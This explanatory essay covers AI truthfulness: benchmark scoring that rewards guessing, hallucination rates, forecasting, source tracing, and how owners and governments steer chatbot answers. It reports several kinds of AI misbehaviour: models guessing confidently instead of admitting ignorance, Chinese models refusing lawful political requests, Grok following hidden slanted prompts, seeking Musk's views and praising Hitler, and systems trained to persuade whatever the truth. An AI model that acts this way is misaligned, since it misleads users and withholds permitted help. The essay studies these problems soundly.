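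Much of the framework still needs working tests, though calibration can already be measured. More explanation is not always better. Marchal and colleagues cite research in which people ignored complex explanations or trusted a system too much simply because it gave an explanation.

### Why models guess

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the statements it calls 80% likely, about 80% should be true. A calibrated system doesn't have to be knowledgeable, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated. But readers can use a calibrated system's confidence to decide which answers most need checking.

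*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often guess instead of saying they don't know. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

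Later training could teach models to say "I don't know", but the tests that companies compete on discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for that answer. Under that scoring, a random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Web search reduces the problem, but guessing still scores better whenever a search finds nothing useful.

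Suppose a model is given 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 20% chance on each of the other 40, and it can distinguish the two groups. It can answer all 100, or answer only the 60 and respond "I don't know" to the rest.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with 1 point off per error | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
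| Answers everything | 65 | 35 | 0 | 65 | 30 | −40 |
| Answers only the 60 | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 54 | 48 |

With no penalty, guessing scores eight points higher than the cautious policy, even though it produces almost 12 times as many wrong answers. With either penalty, the cautious policy scores higher. The penalties also fit Goldman's ranking, whereas counting only correct answers gives a false belief the same score as suspended judgement.

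The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state the threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust how cautiously it answers. A question about mixing medicines might require 90%, and a pub quiz could have no penalty. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also taken off marks for wrong answers.

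A penalty helps much less if the model's confidence is no higher for its good answers than for its guesses. If the model in the example gave every answer a 65% chance of being right, it would answer all 100 questions at a 50% threshold and none at 75%.

### How often leading models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. At the time, all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

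Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, when it failed to answer correctly. In the example above, the rate would be 100% for the model that answers everything and 7% for the cautious one (3 out of 43).

In the autumn of 2026, two of Google's Gemini 4 models guessed least often, at a rate of 4%. Other leading models guessed far more often, though their rates can fall quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October, so the 4% and 51% rates are not directly comparable.

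The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best net score on the test, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate was roughly 57%. A model that got only 30% right and had a rate of 4% would give about 3 wrong answers per 100 questions, but it would leave about 67 unanswered. The model with the third-lowest rate, 8%, was LFM3-1.7B, a very small one.

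Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, because stronger models tend to fail only on harder ones. The rate doesn't measure how confident a wrong answer sounded. The test measures what models can recall, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of answers based on retrieved pages.

### Scoring judgement against events

Forecasting is a good test of judgement, as long as the scoring rewards people and AI systems for reporting what they really think. Unlike a quiz, it doesn't need an examiner who already knows the answer, because the examiner can wait for events to settle the question.

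The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster correctly thinks an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, saying 50% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30.

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLM Ensemble Prediction Capabilities Rival Human Crowd Accuracy* that the combined forecasts of several language models were about as accurate as those of a human crowd. Professional forecasters are harder to match, and they beat AI bots in contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus up to mid-2025. Newer models have since replaced the ones those bots used, so the results do not show how large the gap is now.

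Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about next year's inflation may get a worse forecast than from a bot built for forecasting contests. These contests also favour questions that will be settled within months. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, then asking them about later events. Researchers could then score ten-year forecasts without waiting ten years, if no later information had slipped into the training text. Forecasts could also become harder to score if people trusted them enough to act on them. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail, like the rumours about Metro Bank, could help cause the failure.

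### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

Many disputes are about past events, so nothing that happens later will settle them. A reader then needs to know where a claim came from. *Design Sketches*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI tool that would automatically trace a claim's origin.

Suppose ten news stories say that a town's swimming pool loses £1 million a year. An AI tool for tracing sources would split each story into separate claims, follow the citations back, and estimate the likely source where a story cited nothing. It might find that all ten stories relied on one councillor's speech, and that the town's accounts put the loss at £200,000. It would score the reliability of each link in the chain, taking account of circular citations and conflicts of interest. Readers would see a short summary and could open the full chain.

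A tool that traces claims to their sources could show when ten apparently independent sources all rely on the same one. It could also warn a scientist that a paper depends on a retracted study. Many papers have cited Wakefield's retracted study without mentioning the retraction. AI answers are easy to trace if the system retrieved web pages, but often hard to trace if it relied on its training. Forethought suggests treating unsourced AI answers as weak evidence, which would give companies a reason to provide sources.

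Mistakes would add up along the chain. If the software judged each link correctly 95% of the time, it would get all the links in a five-link chain right only 77% of the time. It would also miss influences that nobody recorded, such as when an article used ChatGPT's list of the best films without crediting it. Readers may also disagree with the software's scores, because how much to trust each source is partly a judgement, even though who cited whom is mostly a matter of fact.

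Cost is another obstacle. Forethought estimates that a related tool that would check every sentence for misleading rhetoric could cost between $1 and hundreds of dollars per hour of reading at late-2025 prices. Sharing the results among thousands of readers would make the tool affordable for popular articles. A simpler first product could show a sentence beside the passage it cites, so readers could see whether the source supports it.

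### The case for starting early

Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of *Truthful AI*, argues for investing in AI tools that help people find out what is true, an area of work called "AI for epistemics." He makes this case in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) and *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024).

Finnveden argues against waiting to build these tools, even if AI will soon make them much cheaper to build, because trust takes time to earn. An institution that wants people to rely on it in several years may need to start building a track record now. It may also be easier to agree on a method before anyone knows what conclusions it will produce. Once an AI system's answers favor one side on immigration, for example, people on the other side have a reason to reject it. AI could also create dangerous problems before it can give good advice on dealing with them.

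Forethought adds that good tools help people recognise other good tools, while bad ones make this harder, so small early differences could grow. It relies mostly on historical evidence, such as the Scientific Revolution and the way cults isolate their members, and accepts that people also adapt and correct themselves. The argument about track records seems stronger, but it applies better to institutions than to models. Companies replace their models so often that a good record in 2026 may be a poor guide to the model they offer in 2029. An organisation that tested every new model by the same rules could build a lasting reputation.

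Forethought also describes how the programme could fail. Most people may never look for these tools, so it suggests building them into websites and browsers that people already use, or giving them to experts whom others rely on. Someone with a political agenda could also present a slanted fact-checker as neutral, and this will take less expertise as AI does more of the development work. Even well-meaning developers could go wrong on questions with no clear answer to test against. If they train a system on what users find enlightening, it may learn to convince them whether or not it is right.

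People may start relying on a mediocre tool before it has earned their trust. Its popularity then makes it look reliable, and it can recommend itself over better rivals. Yet Forethought advises getting some early versions into use even if they are not yet very good. It argues that some tool will come first anyway, so careful developers should not leave that position to others. This argument works only if outsiders can tell which developers are careful, so independent testing should start before a tool becomes popular.

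Forethought lists measures that testers could publish, including the share of a system's statements that are clearly false and how often it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. Testers could also check whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related subjects with the AI. This test could catch a system that misleads people using only true statements.

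### Would people choose the accurate system?

Accuracy may not attract users. Marchal and colleagues point out that someone who wants a quick answer may find a chatbot unhelpful or pedantic if it brings up other perspectives. The evidence on what people prefer is mixed. In the experiments on personal quarrels, people had more trust in the AI that took their side and were more willing to use it again. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot less. None of these studies had people choose between an accurate system and an agreeable one over several months.

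Users can quickly tell whether a chatbot is agreeable, but often can't tell whether it is accurate. In the earlier example, someone who couldn't check the answers would see only that the guessing model answered 100 questions and the cautious one answered 60. Programmers soon find out if code doesn't run, whereas someone who asks about history may never discover a mistake. Accuracy is therefore likely to attract more customers in programming than in history or politics.

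Published test results could help even if few people read them. Forethought expects journalists to use them, and developers can train their models to do better on whatever the tests measure. A hospital or newspaper choosing a system for its staff can also run its own tests. To find out whether error records affect ordinary users' choices, researchers could give people both kinds of chatbot for a few months, show half the participants each chatbot's record, and compare which chatbot the two groups keep using. If the records made little difference, the pressure for accuracy would have to come from developers, large customers or governments.

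## Who controls what AI systems say

Developers, large customers and governments can push AI systems to be more accurate, but they can also push them towards their own views. An owner can change a chatbot directly for every user at once, while outsiders who plant web pages depend on the chatbot finding those pages.

### Four ways to shift an answer

The slowest way to control what AI systems say is through training data. Developers choose which texts a model learns from, but a government can also influence them by filling the web with its own media and censoring the rest. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a public collection of training text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents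 in the collection but about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2 model further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. ChatGPT and Claude show signs of the same influence, although China controls neither of the companies that make them. Waight and colleagues ran a blind comparison on a commercial model, and people rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China than the English one 75% of the time.

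Developers influence what a model says through the guidelines they use to score its replies during training. If the guidelines classify criticism of the company's owner as unfair, the model learns to avoid it.

A company can change what an AI system says even faster through hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt. The company places this text before the user's message in every conversation, and an employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

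Finally, a company can decide which sources a model learns from or retrieves. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing Russian propaganda from the model's training data and cites a list of state-linked sites that Latvia's media regulator had blocked. Such lists miss a lot. Only 12% of the matching documents that Waight and colleagues found came from known government or news sites, because other sites had copied the text.

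### Why a slanted chatbot is hard to spot

Chatbot conversations are mostly private, whereas rival papers can criticise a newspaper's front page and libraries keep copies of it. Chatbots' wording also varies so much that one odd reply could be due to chance. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, found that models adapt their political answers to the user. Two people who compare answers may therefore find differences even if the company has changed nothing.

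Omissions are even less visible. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) points out that researchers can find and count deleted social media posts, but only the user sees a chatbot's refusal.

Hidden influence doesn't always change minds. In the eight-week trial of a chatbot with secret instructions to argue about basic income, users' views barely changed. But that chatbot had to find openings to raise the subject, while an owner who changes the answer to a question people already ask doesn't need one.

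### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling X users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk had promoted. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how Grok raised the subject when people asked about a baseball player's performance and about a picture of a dog.

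xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt. Its statement, reproduced by IT-Online, said the change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, against company policy. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. It did not name the employee responsible.

This was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had found an instruction that stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

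Both changes were unusually easy to detect. Grok answers many questions in public on X, and the May instruction made it change the subject in absurd ways. An instruction that affected only questions about its topic, in private chats, might have lasted much longer.

To look for subtler changes, *The New York Times* put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok that it recreated from old system prompts (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July 2025, updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, mostly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025). The system prompts clearly affected Grok's answers, but they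 did not give xAI precise control over them.

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk complained and promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok then answered "low fertility rates", one of Musk's concerns (Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025)).

Grok 4, released in July 2025, sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by the independent researcher Simon Willison, that the model reasoned it had no opinions of its own and looked for its maker's. An owner's views can therefore influence answers even if no one instructs the model to follow them. xAI then added an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

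These tests measured Grok's answers. They did not measure whether its users changed their minds.

### China's content rules

In China, the government sets political limits by law. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before release. In 2024, 238 services registered.

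Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. No foreign model refused more than 3% of the time. Some of the Chinese models' answers were false. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

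Chinese training data could explain part of the difference, since censors have removed much political material from the Chinese web. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between Chinese and English questions to the same model. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests the Chinese models were not simply worse or more cautious in general. The model with the 10% refusal rate was based on a version released before the rules took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

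Liu and colleagues designed a sharper test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often models refused requests in English:

| Where the activity takes place | Four Chinese models | Four US models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86% | 23% |
| A foreign democracy | 24% | 0% |
| An invented place | 29% | 0.3% |

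The Chinese model Kimi gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers made the same request for Chinese cities, it refused and directed them to official channels.

The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the requests supported the government (54% compared with 24%). This resembles earlier findings about Chinese social media, where censors tolerated some criticism but removed posts that could help people organise. The models tolerated less criticism than those findings would suggest, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised a government.

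Chinese law does not directly explain the American models' 23%, because it does not govern the companies that made them. The models may have learned some caution from their training data, or they may have treated political organising in China as dangerous for the user.

Some of these limits can spread beyond China. A restriction in the model's parameters is present in every copy unless someone trains it out, while anyone who downloads the model avoids a filter on the company's own service. The experiments could not distinguish between the two.

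### America's order on "ideological neutrality"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), sets two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

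The order responds to a real problem. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures because of how its developer had trained it. In 2024, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after complaints about historical inaccuracy. But the only "ideological dogma" the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion, which its author opposes.

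The guidance that followed is milder than the order's title suggests. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies to obtain each model's usage policy, a summary of how it works, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, content filters and the results of bias tests. They can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the government renews it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance bans no particular model.

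AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compared the order to China's state-driven approach and warned that it encourages companies to censor their chatbots. The two are legally very different, because a Chinese company needs approval before it can offer its chatbot to the public, while an American company that ignores the order loses only federal customers. But a company that wants those customers may find it cheaper to change its model for everyone than to maintain two versions.

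The order has clearly affected agencies' paperwork. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and in May the Department of Energy (2026) told its own buyers that agencies must enforce both principles. It is not known whether the order has changed the answers AI systems give. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same products the same questions before and after the contracts changed, and separate the order's influence from that of ordinary updates.

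Under the guidance, agencies may ask which changes a developer made to comply with foreign governments' rules, but there is no matching question on the list about changes made to please the US government.

### Publishing the instructions

If companies publish their system prompts, anyone can look for a political instruction and see when it changed. xAI keeps its prompts in a public repository, and Anthropic publishes its own. In May 2025, they were among the few major companies to publish them, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should behave, which give outsiders a standard to hold them to.

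Publishing an AI system's prompts helps only if the published set is complete. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several instructions, including one with the words "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this instruction had never appeared in the published prompts. He recommended that xAI publish new prompts automatically when it starts using them, instead of relying on staff to copy them across.

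Even a complete prompt leaves out the training data, the feedback rules and any separate filters. After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation were still softer than before it was added, which suggests that something else had changed too.

### Audits of real answers

Audits can detect a slant whatever its cause, because they examine a model's outputs. Matched questions like those of Liu and colleagues are especially useful. If a model helps with a petition in one country but refuses the same petition in another, general caution cannot explain the difference.

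An audit that counts only refusals can miss many evasive replies. When Liu and colleagues repeated their test in Chinese, the gap in refusals between China and foreign democracies fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. But the models often evaded the request instead, for example by redirecting users to official channels. Evasive replies made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

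High refusal rates can also have causes other than censorship. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models sometimes declined to discuss a politician because they lacked information about that person. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda, checked for censorship by adding 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Ten of 19 models treated these claims much like other political topics, but the apparent caution of models from two Chinese developers turned out to be partly political censorship.

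Most auditors write their own questions and test AI systems from the outside, so they may miss what ordinary users see. Waight and colleagues partly solved this by also using questions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations that users had agreed to share, and their main result still held.

An auditor would need a large sample of answers to find a change that affects few of them. If a hidden instruction affects one in 1,000 answers, an auditor who reads 1,000 random answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one affected answer. Reading 3,000 raises the chance to 95%, but the auditor still has to recognise that the answer was affected. Companies have enough conversations for this, but sharing them would threaten users' privacy. An auditor could instead work inside the company and publish only totals, but the company would then control what the auditor saw.

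Auditors also need a standard of neutrality, and people disagree about what it should be. Neutral could mean giving both sides equal space, matching average public opinion or following the experts. Equal space would mislead people about whether vaccines cause autism, while experts cannot settle the moral question of abortion. The test of Grok shows which way the answers moved, but not which version was closest to neutral. A regulator that chose one definition and punished companies for missing it would become an arbiter of truth, and would be as tempted as an owner to favour its own side. It would be safer for regulators to require companies to make disclosures and give auditors access, and to let several auditors publish competing results.

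### Competition between providers

Users who distrust one chatbot can try another, if their government allows it. China, for example, began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Users who can switch will find that models differ in how they describe political figures. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different world regions had different leanings, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

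Having several competing chatbots limits any one owner's influence, but it could also give each political camp its own chatbot. Musk already advertises Grok as less influenced by liberal ideas than its rivals. People who choose a chatbot because it agrees with them may never see the answers from other chatbots that would expose its slant. Competition helps more if people can easily compare chatbots, for example if a newspaper regularly prints several chatbots' answers to the same question. It doesn't help when every company trains its chatbot on the same state media.

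Governments can also buy models from several developers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend this because they worry that a government that relies on one company's model lets that company make value decisions that belong to elected officials. The danger here is that a company influences the government, which is the opposite of the danger in Trump's order.

### Publicly funded systems

A public system could answer questions without serving an owner's commercial or political interests. Some publicly supported models already exist. TildeOpen's developers used a publicly funded European supercomputer, and Swiss universities released Apertus in 2025 along with details of its training data. Publishing such details lets outsiders examine choices that commercial companies usually keep secret. But few people use these models for news, so there is little evidence on whether they would leave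 the public better informed.

Public ownership does not guarantee independence. Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues found that the less free a country's press was, the more favourably commercial models answered questions about its government in the country's main language. This is only a correlation, but it fits their evidence from China. A minister who could rewrite a public chatbot's system prompt would have the same power over its answers as Musk has over Grok's. A public system would need protections like those of an independent broadcaster, including secure funding and editors whom ministers cannot dismiss over answers they dislike.

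Even careful developers have to make political choices. TildeOpen's team filtered Russian text by topic. They argued that Russian law suppresses favourable views of LGBT people, so the surviving text misrepresents what Russians think. Others could reasonably object that the filter replaces the Russian government's selection with a developer's. The team explained its decision, so critics can at least argue about it.

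### Preparing for a crisis

Control over answers matters most when people need information within hours. In January 2026, Seger published a report for the British think tank Demos on how to prepare for such situations. The scenarios its experts imagined included a bank panic, a chemical attack, and a foreign technology superpower using its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

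Seger names seven priorities that emerged in all four scenarios: local news, media literacy, provenance, cybersecurity, AI risk management, crisis protocols for online platforms, and better government planning. The crisis protocols would settle in advance who is responsible for what. After an attack like the one in Southport, for example, a chatbot could state that police had not identified the attacker, give the time of their last statement and link to it.

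Britain has no complete system of this kind. Full Fact (2026) found that responsibility for elections, online safety and crisis communication is split between institutions with unclear or overlapping roles. PoliticsHome reports that Full Fact wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require protocols from the largest platforms, search engines and generative AI systems. The Alan Turing Institute has also called for a crisis plan specifically for AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

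The case for preparation is based on expert exercises and past failures such as Southport. Nobody has shown that a protocol for chatbots would calm a real panic. Official information also has limited influence when, as Seger notes, only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy.

A protocol could become a means of control. A government that can ask companies to display its statement about an attack in every chatbot could also ask them to hide reports of its own mistakes. To reduce this risk, the rules could let officials supply information but not suppress other sources, and could require every request to be public and to expire after a few days. Companies could also run emergency drills in which journalists and auditors check whether the chatbots give the right information and still answer questions critical of the government.
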